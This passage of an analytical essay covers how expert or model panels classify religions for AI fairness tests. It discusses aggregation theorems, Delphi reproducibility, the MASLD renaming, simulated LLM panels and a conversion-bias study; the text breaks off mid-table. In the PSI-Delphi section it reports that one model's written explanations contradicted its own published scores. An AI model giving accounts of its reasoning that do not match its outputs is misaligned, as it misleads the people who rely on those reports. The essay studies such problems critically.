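- It treats all statements equally, so that the same pattern of support always gets the same result.
- Its results are complete, consistent and include whatever they imply.

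The veto rule avoids this theorem only by treating statements unequally, since the whole panel must agree to join two belief systems but any one member can separate them. If the panel had to be unanimous both to join and to separate, it would treat statements equally but leave many questions unanswered. List and Pettit warn that a group using such a rule could end up in "a state of suspended animation".

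Panelists can assign belief systems to named categories instead of comparing pairs. Assigning each belief system to the category most panelists chose then guarantees a partition, but the result can still conflict with something every panelist believes. Suppose three panelists sort Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and Unitarians into "Christian" and "Other". Each panelist puts only one group under "Other", and each chooses a different one. All three groups then have a two-to-one majority for "Christian", so "Other" is empty even though every panelist put a group there.

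Kasher and Rubinstein consider a society whose members decide which of them belong to some group. Everyone thinks the group includes at least one person and excludes at least one, and the collective answer must do the same. If the rule also respects unanimous opinions and decides each person's status only from opinions about that person, one individual's opinion always determines the answer. As a real example, Maniquet and Mongin (2018) mention countries that sort their populations by religion and leave no category empty. For a fairness test, an empty category is a fairly minor problem because the facilitator can delete it.

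### Ways out and what they cost

Every way out gives up at least one of the theorems' conditions, and some of them are reasonable to give up.

#### Voting on whole classifications

If panelists vote on complete classifications, whichever wins is coherent. Google's reviewers similarly commented on complete charts. Fischella and colleagues report that all parties agreed to one late change, removing "Dharma" in version 2.4, and nobody had to check whether the remaining parts fitted together.

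The main difficulty is the number of possible classifications. Three belief systems can be grouped in five ways, five in 52 ways, and 14 in 190,899,322 ways. Panelists can realistically vote only on a shortlist, which gives whoever writes it a lot of power. The votes may also be too scattered to produce a winner. The three experts would each vote for a different classification, and the five blocs would each give their own classification 20% of the vote.

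#### Choosing the closest partition

A facilitator can instead collect every panelist's partition and look for the median partition, the one with the smallest total difference from all of them. The difference between two partitions is the number of pairs that one groups together and the other separates. *NP-hardness of the computation of a median equivalence relation in classification* (Hudry, 2012) traces the median partition to work by S. Régnier in 1965.

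In the three-expert example, the historian's, theologian's and chaplain's partitions each produce four disagreements in total. Keeping all three belief systems apart produces five, and joining only Hinduism and secular humanism produces six. The method therefore rules out two options but leaves a three-way tie between the experts' original classifications. The five blocs' partitions also tie, and no other partition does better. Each of the five overrides exactly one judgment shared by 80% of the panel. For example, bloc 2's partition separates Catholics from Anglicans, and bloc 5's joins Orthodox with Pentecostals.

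Hudry proves that finding a median partition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Bonizzoni, Della Vedova and Dondi (2009) report in *A PTAS for the Minimum Consensus Clustering Problem* that the problem is easy for two partitions but hard even to approximate closely for three. This difficulty matters little for a short list of belief systems, since a computer can check all 190 million partitions of 14 groups. Ties and the method's assumption that every pair matters equally are more serious problems. A tester may care much more about separating Catholics from Jehovah's Witnesses than about separating Lutherans from Anglicans.

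#### Allowing categories to overlap

If categories can overlap, Buddhism can share one with Hinduism and another with secular humanism, which matches all three majorities in the three-expert example. Google's team rejected overlapping diagrams as too complicated, but its paid annotators, who were expert linguists, often put one term in several categories.

Overlapping categories can mislead when testers pool their results. Suppose one category contains Buddhists and Hindus, and another contains Buddhists and secular humanists. If a model scores 2 out of 7 for Buddhists and 6 for each of the other two groups, both categories average 4, and a reader who sees only the averages could think that the model treats all three groups poorly. Overlapping categories work well for finding belief systems and choosing prompts, but testers should also report a score for each belief system.

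#### Letting the facilitator repair the result

The simplest fix is to group any two belief systems connected by a chain of agreed pairings. This puts Hinduism with secular humanism, although two of the three experts want to separate them, and puts all five Christian traditions in one group, although 80% of the panel want to separate Orthodox Christians from Pentecostals.

The repair also makes the grouping of one pair depend on opinions about other pairs, as Kasher and Rubinstein point out. Suppose the historian and the theologian change their minds and keep all three belief systems apart. Their opinion of whether Hinduism and secular humanism belong together hasn't changed, but the repair now separates the two because a majority no longer groups each of them with Buddhism.

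Another repair is to settle the items in order and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. Dietrich and List show that this always gives consistent results, but that the order can change them. In the three-expert example, the first two votes always determine the third answer:

| Pair left until last | Result | Whose classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinduism and secular humanism | All three together | Chaplain's |
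| Buddhism and secular humanism | Buddhism with Hinduism | Historian's |
| Buddhism and Hinduism | Buddhism with secular humanism | Theologian's |

A facilitator who chooses the order can therefore choose which expert wins without changing any votes. Panelists can also gain by misreporting their opinions. Suppose Hinduism and secular humanism come last, and the historian cares most about keeping those two apart. He supports joining Buddhism with Hinduism, but if he votes against it, Hinduism ends up on its own, separate from secular humanism as he wanted.

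List and Pettit suggest a group could give someone authority to decide, but only when a contradiction arises, and let members appeal. That seems sensible for a Delphi study, provided the facilitator publishes both the contradiction and its resolution. Otherwise readers will assume the panel agreed to a grouping that most of its members rejected.

#### Letting communities define themselves

Kasher and Rubinstein also examine the rule that people belong to a group if they say they do. They prove that it is the only rule that meets five conditions:

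- The rule respects unanimous opinions.
- It treats people in the same position alike.
- Extra support never costs anyone their membership.
- If at least one person claims membership, the group is not empty, and if at least one person disclaims it, the group does not include everyone.
- A person's status depends only on opinions about that person and on who else belongs.

Under this rule, Latter-day Saints would be classified as Christian because they call themselves Christians. Kasher and Rubinstein describe their analysis as a purely logical exercise and do not endorse the rule for any real dispute. The rule would be hard to apply on a Delphi panel, because one Latter-day Saint panelist cannot speak for the whole church.

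The rule works for named categories, where each community answers for itself, but not for pairs. If two communities share a group only when both agree, A and B may agree to share one, and so may B and C, while A and C refuse.

### When feedback rounds remove the contradiction

The theorems assume that panelists may hold any combination of partitions. A Delphi study gives them a chance to change their minds, and some combinations produce no inconsistency. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes one such pattern, unidimensional alignment, in which the panelists can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side of those who answer no. With an odd number of panelists, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent whenever that person's are.

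Voting on each pair of belief systems can still give a coherent classification when panelists share a criterion for closeness and disagree only about how close two systems must be to share a group. Suppose the panelists' written reasons convince them all that Buddhism and Hinduism are closer to each other than either is to secular humanism. A strict panelist keeps all three apart, a moderate one groups Buddhism with Hinduism, and a lenient one groups all three. Majority voting gives the moderate panelist's classification. With a larger panel of this kind, requiring 80% agreement to join a pair would also give a coherent classification, though a stricter one.

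Feedback does not always produce a coherent classification, however. In the three-expert example, each expert is in the minority on exactly one pair. If the facilitator returns only the majority answer for each pair and each expert adopts it, all three will group Buddhism with Hinduism and with secular humanism, but keep Hinduism and secular humanism apart. The panel is then unanimous on every item and passes any consensus rule, but its classification is still impossible. Each expert's own answers are now contradictory, whereas in the first round only the combined results were. Asking panelists to sort all the belief systems into groups, instead of rating pairs, would prevent this.

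Written reasons are more likely to help than majority answers, but panelists can accept the same criterion and apply it differently. For example, all three experts might agree to group belief systems by their main source of justification. The historian might say that Buddhists and Hindus rely on introspection and secular humanists on perception. The theologian might say that Buddhists and secular humanists rely on perception and Hindus on testimony. If the chaplain thinks that all three belief systems rely on introspection, the experts will have the same partitions they started with.

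Google's annotation study suggests this worry is realistic. Participants' answers varied most on Introspection, even though they had written definitions of the categories to work from. They agreed more on Testimony, and Fischella and colleagues note that more of the participants had religious identities from that category.

List and Pettit mention that deliberation might bring opinions closer, but cite Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason for caution. A facilitator who hopes for a shared criterion should probably ask about it directly, before asking about any pair, and then have panelists apply it to a few difficult cases such as Buddhism. If their answers still contradict one another, the facilitator will at least know whether they disagree about the criterion or about Buddhism.

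## Whether a different panel would reach the same classification

Suppose 90% of Christians and 40% of everyone else would accept a single category for Indigenous religions. On a panel that is 80% Christian, overall support is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. On a panel that is half Christian, it is 65%. If the category needs 75% agreement, only the first panel would accept it, even though the level of support within each group is the same on both panels.

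Support is 40% + 50% × w, where w is the Christian share of the panel, so it reaches 75% when 70% of panelists are Christian. Of the spiritual-care panelists who gave a religious identification, 79% were Christian, so a panel with that mix would accept the category.

Two panels with the same mix can also differ by chance. If exactly 75% of all eligible people would accept a category, a random panel of 20 has about a 62% chance of giving it the 15 votes required. Two such panels would reach opposite results about 47% of the time. If 95% of eligible people would accept the category, nearly every panel would pass it. The fourth assumption, that another suitable panel would reach the same result, is therefore safest for items on which agreement is already broad and a panel is least needed.

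### Three panels from one list

Panels recruited by the same rules may reach different results. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) formed three panels of nine experts for each of two medical procedures. They chose panelists by stratified random sampling from lists that specialty societies supplied. Each panel rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9, using a method related to Delphi in which panelists also meet for discussion between private ratings.

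| Judgment | Agreement among the panels | Three-way kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Once kappa corrects for chance agreement, the first row no longer looks much better than the third. Agreement of 95% with a kappa of 0.52 implies that chance alone would produce agreement on about 90% of scenarios. That happens when panels call only about one scenario in 18 inappropriate, so most of their agreement is on easy cases.

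When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the remaining disagreement between panels made the proportion of procedures judged inappropriate vary by 100% and the proportion judged necessary vary by 20%. They concluded that the criteria could help compare populations but should not be the only guide to individual patients' care.

Two panels classifying belief systems would probably agree on the easy items and differ mainly on the contested ones. Almost any panel would separate Islam from Buddhism, and a few dozen such items could push overall agreement above 90% even if the panels disagreed on every item about Latter-day Saints. A comparison of two panels should therefore report agreement on the contested items separately.

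### Changing the members

The three panels for each procedure had nearly the same mix of specialties. Other experiments varied the mix or whose opinions the panelists saw.

Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, asked health care managers and family doctors in the UK to rate 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. Managers gave significantly higher ratings than doctors. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned equal numbers from each profession to see either everyone's ratings or only those of their own profession. Participants who saw everyone's ratings changed their own under the influence of the other profession. A doctor's final rating therefore depended partly on whether the feedback included managers' ratings.

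Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups, and found a similar divide across health care. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other practitioners do, and people who have to meet performance criteria are more critical of those criteria. The gap was considerable on a nine-member panel about surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms, where vascular surgeons gave an average rating of 5.6 and the other members 4.3 (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997, *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*).

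Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence that characteristics of participants or groups, other than specialty, affect the result. Panels from different countries reached different results, but in no consistent direction.

Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) report a larger experiment in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*. In it, 346 people in 20 groups rated 64 scenarios about mental health treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain. Some groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), while others also included mental health professionals. Ratings differed most by profession, and less by age and sex. For example, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome about 1.2 points lower on a nine-point scale than mental health professionals did.

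Mixing the professions had no significant effect of its own on how people revised their ratings. People moved about 0.3 points toward the group median for each point they had started above or below it, much like the drifting panelists in the earlier algebra with a = 0.3. But the composition of the panel can still affect a group's result, which was the median of its members' ratings. Replacing GPs with mental health professionals can change that median even if the panelists don't influence each other.

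### Changing the feedback

In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) studied patients and health professionals choosing the most important items to measure or discuss in three kinds of surgery. After the first round, half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw the patients' and professionals' ratings separately. An item stayed on the list after the second round if at least 70% rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3.

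The type of feedback made little difference to how many ratings people changed or by how much, but it did affect which items they kept. In the colorectal cancer study, patients who saw only other patients' ratings kept 15 of 46 items, while those who saw both groups' ratings kept 13. Only nine items were on both lists. Across the three studies, the two kinds of feedback led to different decisions on 3% to 22% of items.

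Some of these differences make sense. In the first round, patients gave "passing blood" an average rating of 7 and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of patients who saw only patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' rating. But professionals had rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients had, and patients who saw the professionals' rating were less likely to call it essential (56%, compared with 74% of those who saw only patients' ratings).

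Chance probably accounts for some of the differences, since the colorectal study had only about 43 patients in each arm. A second arm with identical feedback would have shown how often two such groups disagree by chance. The effect on agreement between patients and professionals is more convincing because it appeared in all three studies. Seeing both groups' ratings raised agreement on which items to keep from 65% to 74%, from 82% to 94% and from 65% to 78%.

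Not every trial has found that the type of feedback has an effect. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, by MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, found no evidence of a difference between the strategies when patients and health professionals chose outcomes for prostate cancer research. Initial agreement in that trial was high. This fits part of the evidence from Brookes and colleagues, whose breast reconstruction study began with 91% agreement between patients and professionals and had few items that depended on the feedback.

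All these experiments come from medicine, where panelists share much of their training and can consult the same clinical trials. Panelists from different religions share less, so who sits on the panel could matter more, though this is a guess. The finding about stakes seems most likely to carry over, because a community that a test will describe resembles the practitioners who have to meet performance criteria, and its members may object to categories that engineers find adequate. The lack of a difference between countries is less reassuring, because a country's laws and majority religion can affect what its people count as a religion far more than they affect views on treating back pain.

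### Two new names for one liver disease

Two consensus processes renamed nonalcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) within three years. The old name describes what does not cause the disease. In *MAFLD*, Eslam and colleagues (2020) reported that experts had agreed the name was outdated and suggested "metabolic (dysfunction) associated fatty liver disease". *Current understanding and future perspectives on the impact of changing NAFLD* describes the panel as select experts from 22 countries.

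Three large liver associations then ran a Delphi study with 236 panelists from 56 countries, using four online surveys and two meetings. *A multisociety Delphi consensus statement on new fatty liver disease nomenclature* (Rinella, Lazarus and colleagues, 2023) reports the resulting name, "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", or MASLD.

| | MAFLD (2020) | MASLD (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
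| Word for fat in the liver | Fatty | Steatotic |
| Metabolic requirement | Diabetes, excess weight or at least two other risk factors | At least one of five risk factors |
| People who drink more alcohol | Same category | Separate category, MetALD, within set limits |

Both panels rejected the old name and based the new one on metabolism, but they disagreed about the exact name and the boundaries of the disease. A panel on belief systems would also find naming and setting boundaries the hardest decisions.

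The second panel was much larger, but 82% of the clinicians and researchers who gave a specialty were hepatologists (liver specialists), and only 7% were endocrinologists, who treat metabolic disorders such as diabetes. About 82% of the panelists worked in high-income countries, and 11% came from patient organisations.

Rinella and colleagues set the consensus rule at 67% in advance. The panel voted 74% in favour of the view that the old name was flawed enough to consider changing it, which would have failed a 75% rule. Only 61% considered "nonalcoholic" stigmatising and 66% "fatty", so neither passed. The vote on "fatty" missed by about one percentage point, or two or three panellists, and a few more patients on the panel might have changed the result. MDedge, a medical news outlet, also reported that the vote on "fatty" never reached the threshold.

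The new name dropped both words, although the panel had not reached consensus that they were stigmatising. This may be consistent, since people can prefer "steatotic" for other reasons, and a committee from outside the process made the final recommendation on the acronym and the diagnostic criteria. But Rinella and colleagues call the new terms "nonstigmatising", which suggests that the old ones were stigmatising.

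The dispute had begun before the second panel met. *Renaming NAFLD to MAFLD* describes rapid support for the 2020 proposal in Latin America, North Africa and the Middle East. Critics objected that the proposal kept the word "fatty", mixed different causes of disease and might disrupt drug development by changing who qualified for trials. Rinella told MDedge that her colleagues had expected the 2020 paper to start a conversation, but "it became a full-court press".

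A large Delphi study backed by major societies produced a new standard name, MASLD, but the old name, NAFLD, is still in use. After 2023, doctors worried that they could no longer apply older research to patients with the new diagnosis. *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*, a 2025 update, describes new cohort studies that largely resolve this concern, and European guidelines that treat NAFLD and MASLD as synonyms. *The NLRP3 inflammasome in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, a 2026 review, keeps the original terms in its discussion because most of the existing literature uses them.

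COSMIN, a project on how to judge health questionnaires, is a more successful example. Its Delphi panel also used a 67% rule, and agreed on a taxonomy that divides the quality of a questionnaire into reliability, validity and responsiveness. Researchers who review questionnaires now use these terms widely. They had a practical reason to adopt a common vocabulary, and the taxonomy came with a checklist. Its categories also did not bear on anyone's identity. Engineers could come to accept a belief classification in much the same way, but the people it describes would still have reasons to dispute it.

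### Who counts as an expert on a belief system

*From Opinions to Outcomes*, a 2026 guide for researchers in critical care, says there is no consensus on how to create an expert panel. It suggests 10 to 15 people if their backgrounds are similar and up to 20 if they vary. A panel of 20 with one member from each of the 14 groups in the conversion test would have room for six other people.

The guide's examples of expertise include years of clinical experience, publications and membership of professional societies. Equivalent criteria for belief systems would favour scholars and senior clergy. Scholars can compare traditions and know how they have changed, but they may know a religion's texts better than the words its members use today. Clergy know the official doctrine and can sometimes speak for an institution, but they may also have a stake in the answer, for example when a bishop is asked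 whether a breakaway church should have its own entry.

Lay members know what they call themselves and which remarks they find insulting. Former members may know about pressures that current members prefer not to discuss. Some communities regard former members as hostile and would reject a classification they had helped to write. But former members have experience of leaving a religion, which the conversion test asked models about.

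Different items need different experts. A facilitator could ask lay members which names to use in prompts, scholars and clergy whether two churches share a doctrine, and former members whether a prompt about leaving the group is realistic. Pooling everyone's ratings on every item gives a scholar's guess about everyday language the same weight as a member's knowledge of it.

Medical researchers have often left the people most affected out of Delphi panels. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, which summarises earlier reviews, found that 2% to 27% of Delphi studies included patients. *Enhancing Patient-Centered Health Technology Assessment*, a 2026 study of spinal muscular atrophy, instead used a panel of 12 patients and caregivers from 12 EU countries. All of them were active in advocacy groups and felt comfortable representing patients in their country. Their experience is useful, but feeling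 comfortable representing patients doesn't mean that those patients chose them. A Sikh whom a facilitator finds through an interfaith group would be in the same position.

#### Who recruits

Much of the classification depends on who recruits the panel. *A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum* used snowball sampling, in which experts suggest other experts. This can reach people the organisers don't know, but people tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do. The paper acknowledges that other participants might have reached a different consensus. *Setback distances for unconventional oil and gas development* acknowledges the same limitation and adds that its panel should have included people from the petroleum industry.

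Nominations by religious organisations can exclude the people whose classification is disputed. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but many other Muslims do not accept them as part of Islam. If a facilitator asks a national Muslim council to nominate five panelists, the council may well nominate no Ahmadis, and the panel will then classify them without any Ahmadi members. Adding one Ahmadi would give the facilitator an argument to circulate but would barely change the percentages. If the other 19 members of a panel all disagree with the Ahmadi member, the item still passes with 95% agreement.

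Panelists also select themselves. Carpenter and colleagues invited thousands of clinicians, but only 6.8% took part in the groups that met and 8.8% in the groups that worked by mail. People who agree to classify religions may care more than most about where the boundaries lie.

#### Who leaves

In the trials by Brookes and colleagues, 11% to 26% of participants dropped out between rounds. They cite earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. Their departure alone can create a consensus. If 14 of 20 panelists (70%) support a category, it fails a 75% threshold. If two of the six opponents then leave and nobody changes their mind, support rises to 14 of 18 (78%) and the category passes. A facilitator can check for this by recalculating the first-round result for only the people who stayed.

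### Quotas and separate thresholds

Quotas prevent the most obvious imbalances, but somebody has to decide each group's share. Allocating seats by population would give Christians and Muslims more than half of a global panel, while giving every group equal seats would give Jains as many votes as Christians. Both rules are defensible, but a category that Christians and Muslims favour and smaller groups reject could pass under the first and fail under the second.

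A facilitator also needs a list of belief systems before setting quotas for them. If the list has one entry for Islam, Ahmadis have no reserved seat from which to request their own entry. Quotas can therefore make the panel reflect the draft classification it is supposed to review. Leaving some seats open for groups to apply would reduce this problem, though it would favour well-organised groups.

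Requiring 75% agreement within each group, instead of across the whole panel, keeps the result from depending on the proportion of panelists from each group. In the opening example, the category fails on both panels because only 40% of non-Christians accept it. Brookes and colleagues similarly applied their rule to patients and professionals separately.

Separate thresholds for each tradition become impractical with many small groups. Suppose a panel has three members from each of ten traditions, so that 75% agreement within a tradition requires all three. If each panelist independently has an 80% chance of accepting a category, the chance that all three members from a given tradition accept it is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance that all 30 panelists accept it is about 0.1%. A category with wide support in every tradition would almost never pass, and any single panelist could block it.

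Random selection within quotas is fairer than choosing acquaintances, but Shekelle and colleagues selected panelists randomly and their panels still differed. A second panel is still the most direct test of the fourth assumption. If that costs too much, the facilitator can publish each group's results and the panel composition at which the decision would change. Readers would then see, for example, that the category of Indigenous religions passes only if at least 70% of the panel is Christian.

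### Panels of language models

A simulated panel costs far less than a human one, and researchers can run it repeatedly. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave copies of a language model different professional roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and asked them for estimates. In the main test of accuracy, they showed the panel the results for other AI agents and asked it to estimate one agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

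Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Each panelist answered only once, so the test measures what the models could infer from the evidence rather than any benefit from rounds of feedback.

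Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with two human panels that had estimated the risk of successful malware development. The human panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points, another sign that expert panels can disagree widely. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of one of the human panels.

The simulated panelists varied much less than their job descriptions suggest. On a separate set of questions about ransomware, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. If one model plays an imam, a nun and an atheist, and all three soon agree, the agreement may come mostly from the model they share, although religious roles might produce more variety than security jobs.

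Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce expert consensus on topics such as insomnia and concussion. The model matched 95% of the published conclusions from six sources. Speed and Metwally told it to use only public evidence from before each study, but that instruction cannot remove later publications from what it learned in training. A second test with six new experts avoided part of this problem. The model's answers matched the direction of the experts' judgment on 95% of 20 items, but its explanations lacked their practical experience.

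Classifying belief systems is closer to the value question in Khan and Prithula's *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi*. Three models scored how strongly education regulators are obliged to protect six things, including students, knowledge and institutions. By the second round, the models ranked all six in the same order and gave identical scores to four of them.

The published first-round scores also show close agreement, but one model's explanations don't match them. It wrote that it had lowered its score for institutions from 7, whereas the table shows that score rising from 5 to 5.5, and its explanations for four other scores also conflict with the table. The models probably disagreed more at the start than the table suggests, and one of them then switched from its own ordering to the others'. Khan and Prithula acknowledge that language models lack lived experience and have less legitimacy than human experts,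 and they recommend such panels mainly for early work that people then review.

A fairness test is also circular if the model being tested helps choose the belief systems. A model that has little information about Yazidis may leave them off the list, and the test will then miss how it treats them. A second model can catch the omission only if it has different gaps, and models trained on much the same text may have the same ones. Greater accuracy on cybersecurity questions wouldn't solve this, because there is no hidden score to check a list of religions against.

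Simulated panels could still help test a questionnaire before people see it. In the ransomware study, four of the five panelists on each model misread a question about the cost of ransom payments because the briefing listed two relevant figures. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, and the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates moved to within 6% of the human median. A facilitator could use a similar trial run to check whether panelists take "Should Christians be a separate entry?" to mean one entry for all Christians or one for each denomination.

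## How the choice of categories changes the bias that is measured

The fifth assumption was that the categories panelists agree on are the right ones for detecting bias. This depends partly on how models respond to each group, which panelists usually don't know when they vote. For example, two panels could agree on a single entry for Christians, and that category could still hide the bias testers are looking for.

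### What makes a category valid

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status or a model's unfairness to a religion. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, but the inference can be wrong.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to computer systems. One of its examples is software that picks US patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted future costs instead. Because Black patients often had less access to care, they cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

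Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. The examples in the last column apply these aspects to belief categories.

| Aspect | Question | Possible problem with a belief category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A model that often insults Catholics gets a perfect "Christian" score |
| Content | Does the measurement cover everything it should, and nothing else? | A test of "religion" has no Indigenous traditions |
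| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measurements of the same thing? | A group does well in one test and badly in another |
| Discriminant | Does it capture something else by mistake? | "Jewish" prompts measure attitudes to an ethnic group |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Sikhs get a good score but Sikh users complain more than others |
| Hypothesis | Does it support reasonable expectations? | A model trained on anti-Muslim text shows no change |
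| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers improve replies about "Christians" and never check Jehovah's Witnesses |

A panel can help with some of the seven aspects of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. Its members may notice that a tradition is missing or that nobody uses a particular name. But their agreement is not one of the seven aspects, and Jacobs and Wallach also leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. They criticise an earlier proposal to measure how similar people are by a standard "as agreed upon by society", because the phrase hides how hard it is to choose and test such a standard.

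A measure can be invalid even if everyone agrees on it. Everyone who worked on the patient software could have agreed that cost was a good substitute for need, and the software would still have missed the same patients. Agreement between tests can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that tools for predicting reoffending will tend to give similar scores if they all count arrests instead of crimes. Likewise, ten fairness tests that each treat Christians as a single category could all miss the same problem.

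Testers can measure a model's bias even when experts disagree about the categories. If a panel splits ten to ten on whether Catholics and Protestants need separate entries, a tester can still put both names into the same prompt. If the model consistently responds more favorably to one, that difference is a property of the model, whichever half of the panel was right.

### The conversion test in detail

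The 20 models in the conversion test by Israelsen and colleagues came from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered the 182 prompts without any chat history, user profile or special instructions.

The team took three Christian and two unaffiliated groups from Pew Research Center's survey of religion in the United States. They added Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs and the two largest branches of Islam, then three minority religions to see how models treat less represented groups. Leaving out Eastern Orthodox Christians and Historically Black Protestants limited Christianity's share of the list. But two of the minority religions, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses, also call themselves Christians, and counting them, five of the 14 categories are Christian.

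#### The judge

The team chose GPT 5.4 to score the replies because, of six candidate models, it did best on a combination of self-consistency and agreement with the others. GPT 5.4 was also one of the 20 models in the test, so it scored its own replies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models used as judges, since their scores are also measurements.

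Six people checked the judge by scoring 28 replies, four for each point on its seven-point scale. Their scores agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), and the judge's scores agreed closely with their consensus (0.90). The judge's score was within one point of that consensus in 88% of comparisons.

The judge's scores still seem to exaggerate differences between replies. In the published sample, human raters gave an average of about 3.1 to the four replies that the judge scored 2 and about 5.1 to the four that it scored 6, so the judge's four-point gap was only about two points for people. The team picked the replies by the judge's scores, which would produce some of this shrinkage anyway, but the smaller human gap is a reason to trust the direction of an asymmetry more than its size.

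The judge and the human raters agreed least on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the judge scored 0.8 points higher. For example, when Gemini called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution", the judge gave the reply 7 and the human raters gave it 5.7. Israelsen and colleagues explain that Gemini often suggested combining two religions, which people read as encouragement and the judge read as discouragement. But that would make the judge's scores lower. The cause is therefore unclear, and the difference could distort results for religions that people commonly combine.

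#### The metrics

For each religion, J is the average score of replies about joining it and L is the average score of replies about leaving it. The difference, J − L, is its join-minus-leave score. Two formulas then summarise how a model treats the whole list:

asymmetry = average over religions of |J − L|

dispersion = average over religions of (|J − mean J| + |L − mean L|)

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, and "mean J" and "mean L" are the model's averages across all religions. For example, a model might score 6 on moves into or out of Hinduism and 4 on all other moves. It has no asymmetry because its joining and leaving scores always match, but its dispersion is above zero because its scores for Hinduism differ from those for other religions.

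#### The results

Every model showed some asymmetry. The Claude models discouraged conversion on average, and all the others encouraged it. Grok 4.20 had by far the largest asymmetry. Its reply scored 2 when a Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism and 7 when a Buddhist felt drawn to Catholicism.

Which religion a person left and which they joined accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores. Differences between models accounted for 15%, and the way particular models treated particular religions accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% includes chance and anything specific to one pair of religions.

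The team also compared other groups with Catholics. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheists. The odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses and 17% lower for atheists.

For nine of the 14 groups, the models did not reach the team's threshold for general agreement on whether joining or leaving was favoured. The paper gives this threshold as more than 75% in one place (at least 16 of the 20 models) and two-thirds in another (at least 14). For Buddhists, joining and leaving came out about equal on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it.

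#### Asymmetry and bias

Israelsen and colleagues consider a model coherent if it encourages every conversion or questions every one. They don't call the asymmetries bias, because religions really do differ. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is a point about discriminant validity. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned people against becoming Jehovah's Witnesses, it mentioned the shunning of former members and deaths after refused blood transfusions. A low score for joining may therefore partly measure the harms of membership.

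The judge's instructions described the task as detecting bias, so they did not make the same distinction. The team acknowledges that this may have affected the scores.

Some asymmetries are harder to explain by real differences between religions. Grok told the Catholic that trying Buddhist meditation did not require giving up Catholicism, but told the Buddhist that the attraction might be "what Christians call grace". Both religions accept converts, so openness to new members does not explain the contrast.

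### Merging and splitting groups

Suppose a model's join-minus-leave scores are +0.6 for Catholics, 0 for Mainline Protestants and −0.6 for Evangelicals. The average asymmetry is (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4. If a tester merges the three into one Christian group, and the model's replies about "Christians" are an average of its replies about the three, the positive and negative scores cancel and the asymmetry is zero. The model still favours Catholics and disfavours Evangelicals, but the test no longer detects either bias.

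The mismatches between categories and members in the Google sentiment test suggest that real replies to "Christian" might not be an average. But averaging existing results has the same effect, and real data contain examples. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to play people of different religions and name the main emotion they would feel in 7,586 situations. They used five religions, splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants to make six religious groups, and added a non-religious persona. They also varied how observant the person was.

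For "cultural" believers, who identify with a religion's heritage but don't practise it, the smallest Llama 2 model gave these answers:

| Emotion | Catholic | Protestant | Average of the two | Muslim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
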